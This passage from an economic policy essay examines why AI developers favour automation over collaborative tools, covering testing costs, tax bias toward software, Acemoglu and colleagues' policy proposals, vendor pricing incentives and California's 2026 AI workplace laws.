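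The waste, however, depends on pay being unable to adjust. In the first example, if the worker could offer to stay for $23, both she and her employer would be better off than with the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the premium as fixed, which is reasonable where a national union contract or a licensing rule sets it. Their evidence is also limited because the data end before generative AI and cover the automation that firms adopted, not the collaborative tools they turned down.

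### What developers find easy to build and sell

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies are good at building and marketing automation software, so they keep making it. Start-ups follow because they build on those companies' platforms and often hope to sell to them. In the July essay translated by Huxiu, Acemoglu also blames technology leaders' low opinion of human skills.

If this left profitable tools unbuilt, an outsider could build them, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the market might correct itself in time. There are some signs of such a correction. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation.

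Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science that treats AGI as the field's highest goal. Unger and Narayanan agree that economic incentives are only part of the explanation, and point to the culture and curricula of university departments. These factors could well affect which problems researchers choose, but the effect is hard to test because a laboratory that pursued AGI out of conviction would behave much like one that expected automation to make the most money.

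A more practical obstacle is the cost of testing with people. Suppose users succeed at a task 60% of the time with one version of an assistant and 65% with the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a developer needs about 1,470 sessions with each version, or 2,940 in total. At half an hour a session, that is 1,470 hours of people's time, or about $59,000 at $40 an hour and $147,000 at $100 an hour. The developer would have to pay this again for every design change, whereas a program can check thousands of an agent's solo attempts overnight. Trials of real outcomes take even longer. The Swedish breast-screening trial took nearly five years to produce its final results.

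High costs alone don't mean the market is failing, but competitors can easily copy what a developer learns from such tests. If a company spends a year finding out which explanations help nurses catch errors, its competitors can see the answer in the finished product. Each company then has a reason to let another pay for the tests. This is a standard argument for public funding of research, and it applies whatever happens to wages.

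### Whether collaborative tools are simply a worse investment

Firms may avoid collaborative tools because the tools don't work well enough. In the experiments with generative AI that measured synergy, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. A firm that buys an autonomous system for a task like the ones tested may be making the right choice. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the earlier meta-analysis themselves and conclude that researchers need to learn how to design better combinations.

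Developers may also expect autonomous agents to overtake their tools. Suppose a collaborative tool for insurance assessors costs $10 million to develop and would earn $4 million a year. If each year has a 20% chance of being the tool's last, the tool lasts five years on average and earns $20 million. If the chance is 50%, it lasts two years on average and earns $8 million, less than it cost to develop.

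Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is probably distant and that treating it as certain would be foolish. But a tool for insurance assessors becomes obsolete as soon as an agent can assess claims, which doesn't require AGI. Since they published in February 2026, the share of delegated research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided has risen steeply. That makes short lifetimes for collaborative tools more plausible, at least in work that resembles software research.

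### Steering the technology with public money

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine policy proposals. Four would steer the technology through public purchasing in health care and education, more AI expertise in government, research grants, and prizes. The other five would change firms' incentives through taxes, competition policy, a stronger voice for workers, legal protection for workers' expertise, and looser occupational licensing.

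Public purchasing has the most money behind it. American government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion of health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. The government could set goals for tools that support nurses and teachers, and change what it pays for care given by nurse practitioners who use AI. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that the government can spread a technology quickly, though not that it can choose one that helps workers.

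Acemoglu and colleagues think the government lacks the expertise to choose well, so they propose an AI division to advise other agencies. They would direct some research grants towards AI that supports good decisions and learning. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. They prefer prizes to contracts for some projects, because prizes lead competitors to try different designs. They note that most of the firms China subsidises in this way eventually fail, and doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

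Tadepalli objects that nobody can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how the economy will respond to it. In his example, a prize committee judging the search tool for US patent examiners couldn't know in advance whether the Patent Office would use the time saved to employ fewer examiners.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the Patent Office is part of the government, which can both pay for the tool and decide how many examiners to keep. The same is largely true of schools. A programme that gave teachers an AI assistant could also pay for extra teachers, so funders wouldn't have to guess whether schools would hire them. The objection is much stronger for private industry, where a funder has no say in hiring.

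A funder could also certify a narrower claim about how a tool affects its users' performance. Before buying a tool for nurses, a health service can test whether nurses make better decisions with it, whether they improve on what it does alone, and whether they still perform well when it is switched off. In the Turkish school experiment, an exam without AI was enough to distinguish the chatbot that harmed learning from the tutor that did not. These tests would not predict nurses' wages, so passing them would not make a tool pro-worker in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense.

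Another option is to delay part of the payment. A developer might receive half of a prize when the tool works, and the other half three years later if pay and employment at workplaces using it have held up compared with similar workplaces without it. The decision to pay the second half would then rest on measured effects rather than a forecast. But the prize would be less attractive, because developers don't control the customers and employers who would influence those effects.

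### How taxes favour software over labour

Tax changes largely avoid the problem of certification, because a payroll tax cut applies to every employer, whatever tools they use. The most detailed estimate of the tax code's current bias towards automation comes from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's 2020 paper, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the paper estimates an effective tax rate of 25.5% on labour, including income and payroll taxes, and 5% on software and equipment. Brookings' summary of the paper, *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?*, gives a labour rate above 28.5%, which would make the bias larger.

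At 25.5%, a worker who takes home $100 costs her employer $134. A machine that has to earn its owner $100 after tax costs the employer $105. The machine could therefore use more resources than the worker and still be cheaper, up to a ratio of

$$\frac{1-t_{\text{machine}}}{1-t_{\text{labour}}} = \frac{0.95}{0.745} \approx 1.28$$

where each t is a tax rate. The table repeats the calculation for other rates on machines. It keeps labour's rate at 25.5% except in the last row, which uses the rates that the three economists' model finds best for households.

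| | Tax on labour | Tax on software and equipment | Resources a machine can use and still be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.5% | about 20% | 7% more than the worker |
| 2010s | 25.5% | about 10% | 21% more |
| After the 2017 tax cuts | 25.5% | 5% | 28% more |
| Best rates in the model | 18.2% | 26.7% | 10% less |

These ratios are simplified, because taxes on capital fall mostly on the owner's profit and not on the whole cost of a machine. The present bias is therefore slightly larger than the table suggests, but raising the tax on machines would also change firms' choices less.

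Low taxes on software make collaborative tools cheaper too, but the labour of the people who use them is taxed at the higher rate. Suppose an autonomous system can do a job for $115 before tax, while a worker with a collaborative tool can do it for $100, of which $60 is labour and $40 is software. After tax, the autonomous system costs $121 and the worker with the tool costs $123, so the firm picks the autonomous system, the more wasteful option. If labour and software were taxed at the same rate, the firm would pick the worker with the tool.

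Much of the fall in the tax on machines came from letting firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, which Congress made permanent in 2025. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, puts the cost at around $2 trillion over ten years and warns that the rule can make a loss-making investment profitable if the firm borrows to pay for it. For example, a firm borrows at 6% to buy a $100 machine that will return $105 after a year. Without taxes, it would lose $1. With a 21% profit tax, the immediate deduction saves it $21, so it borrows only $79. A year later, it keeps $83 of the return after tax. Because the interest is also deductible, it owes slightly less than that and ends up about 20 cents ahead.

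This is how an effective tax rate can fall below zero. *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (Pomerleau, 2026) discusses an estimate by Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center that investment in computer equipment faces a rate of minus 46%. That is far below the 2020 paper's 5% rate for software and equipment of all kinds.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best rates would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. They also estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 for each job created. Cutting labour taxes instead would have cost less than $46,000 per job, partly because it would not have encouraged more automation. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how easily machines can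 replace people.

If the government can't reach the best rates, the model supports a separate tax of about 10% on automation. A firm would then replace a worker only if the machine saved more than that, which would discourage so-so automation without deterring the use of very productive machines. But a tax authority would have to decide which software counts as automation, so Tadepalli's objection applies to this tax as much as to a prize. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists both a robot tax and equal tax treatment of labour and capital, without recommending either.

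Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* criticises the 2020 paper for ignoring the productive work people can do once a machine frees them from, say, a supermarket checkout. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later study partly answers this by finding that displaced workers tended to move to lower-paying jobs. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, expect a tax aimed only at AI to do far less than its supporters hope, and would rather reform taxes on capital in general.

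Tadepalli considers the proposals on incentives coherent but thinks they are about redistribution rather than building a different kind of AI. This is only partly true of the tax proposals, because equal tax rates would change which tool the firm buys in the $115 example, and developers build what they expect firms to buy.

### Other ways to change firms' incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues want competition authorities to examine mergers more strictly, so that start-ups have customers and buyers other than a few dominant companies. In his July essay, Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising. These measures would help most if incumbents' habits are holding collaborative tools back. If the reason is instead that automation is more profitable, a more competitive industry may just automate faster.

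Legal protection for expertise addresses the worry in *The Turing Trap* that workers lose bargaining power once their know-how becomes software. Firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' work, and few people would willingly train their own replacement. If workers owned the records of their work, they could charge for them or refuse to share them. In his essay, Acemoglu similarly calls for a market in high-quality data from experts. Payment would compensate today's experts, but it wouldn't protect people who enter the occupation after the system has learned it.

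Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners and paralegals use AI to do work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. Acemoglu and colleagues support it because licensing rules could otherwise stop workers from using the abilities that the new tools give them. But it is in some tension with the aim of making expertise more valuable, and is closer to what Agrawal and colleagues recommend.

### What companies and workers can do without new laws

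Unger and Narayanan propose steering AI from the bottom up, through the market. This works only if collaborative agents are worth buying, so their research agenda concentrates on making agents faster and easier to check. Large customers could help by asking vendors both how well a product performs alone and how well people perform with it. If enough of them asked, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for tests with people.

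A company's description of its product is a poor guide to what it is building. Cohen (2026), in *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, argues for putting people at the centre with AI as an amplifier, but runs a company that sells infrastructure for AI agents. Tadepalli quotes a May 2026 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company wants to "augment and elevate people". Tadepalli regards such talk as a more palatable alternative to admitting that AI companies plan to automate almost all work.

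A seller's pricing may be better evidence of its incentives. A company that charges $50 a month for each worker who uses its tool earns $10,000 a month from a customer with 200 workers, and half as much if the customer cuts its staff to 100. It therefore has a reason to keep those workers useful. A company that charges for each conversation its agent closes without human help earns more when people do less of the work. Intercom weakened that incentive in March 2026, without any change in the law, when it began to bill for some planned handoffs to a human as well.

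Workers can also influence which tools their employer buys and how it uses them, as Hollywood's screenwriters did by striking. Workers know which parts of a job waste their time and which parts keep them skilled, which a developer can't easily learn from a benchmark. But they may oppose a tool that would help customers or newcomers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that some workers resist even pro-worker tools, because they would have to learn new skills and change their habits.

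### California's workplace laws

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's federation of labour unions sponsored two of them and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed those two, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. One of these, Senate Bill 947, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers solely on an automated system's decision. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

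The two Assembly bills concern surveillance. One restricts AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and the other generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Acemoglu and colleagues consider intrusive monitoring far worse for workers than automation. They describe a call-centre company in Colombia whose software watches employees at home and sends managers a screenshot if someone eats at their desk.

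According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), related laws signed the same day protect doctors' right to use their own judgment when they consult AI tools, and require public colleges and universities to train students and staff in AI. These laws limit how employers and professionals use AI, but they don't make collaborative tools cheaper to build or buy.

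The union federation's other bill, Senate Bill 951, could improve the evidence. Employers in California already have to give notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures, and they will now have to include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses. This could help researchers who study payrolls, because they usually can't tell which firms use AI. But the notices will leave out much of the effect, because employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen mainly through reduced hiring, and employers don't have to give notice when they leave a vacancy unfilled.
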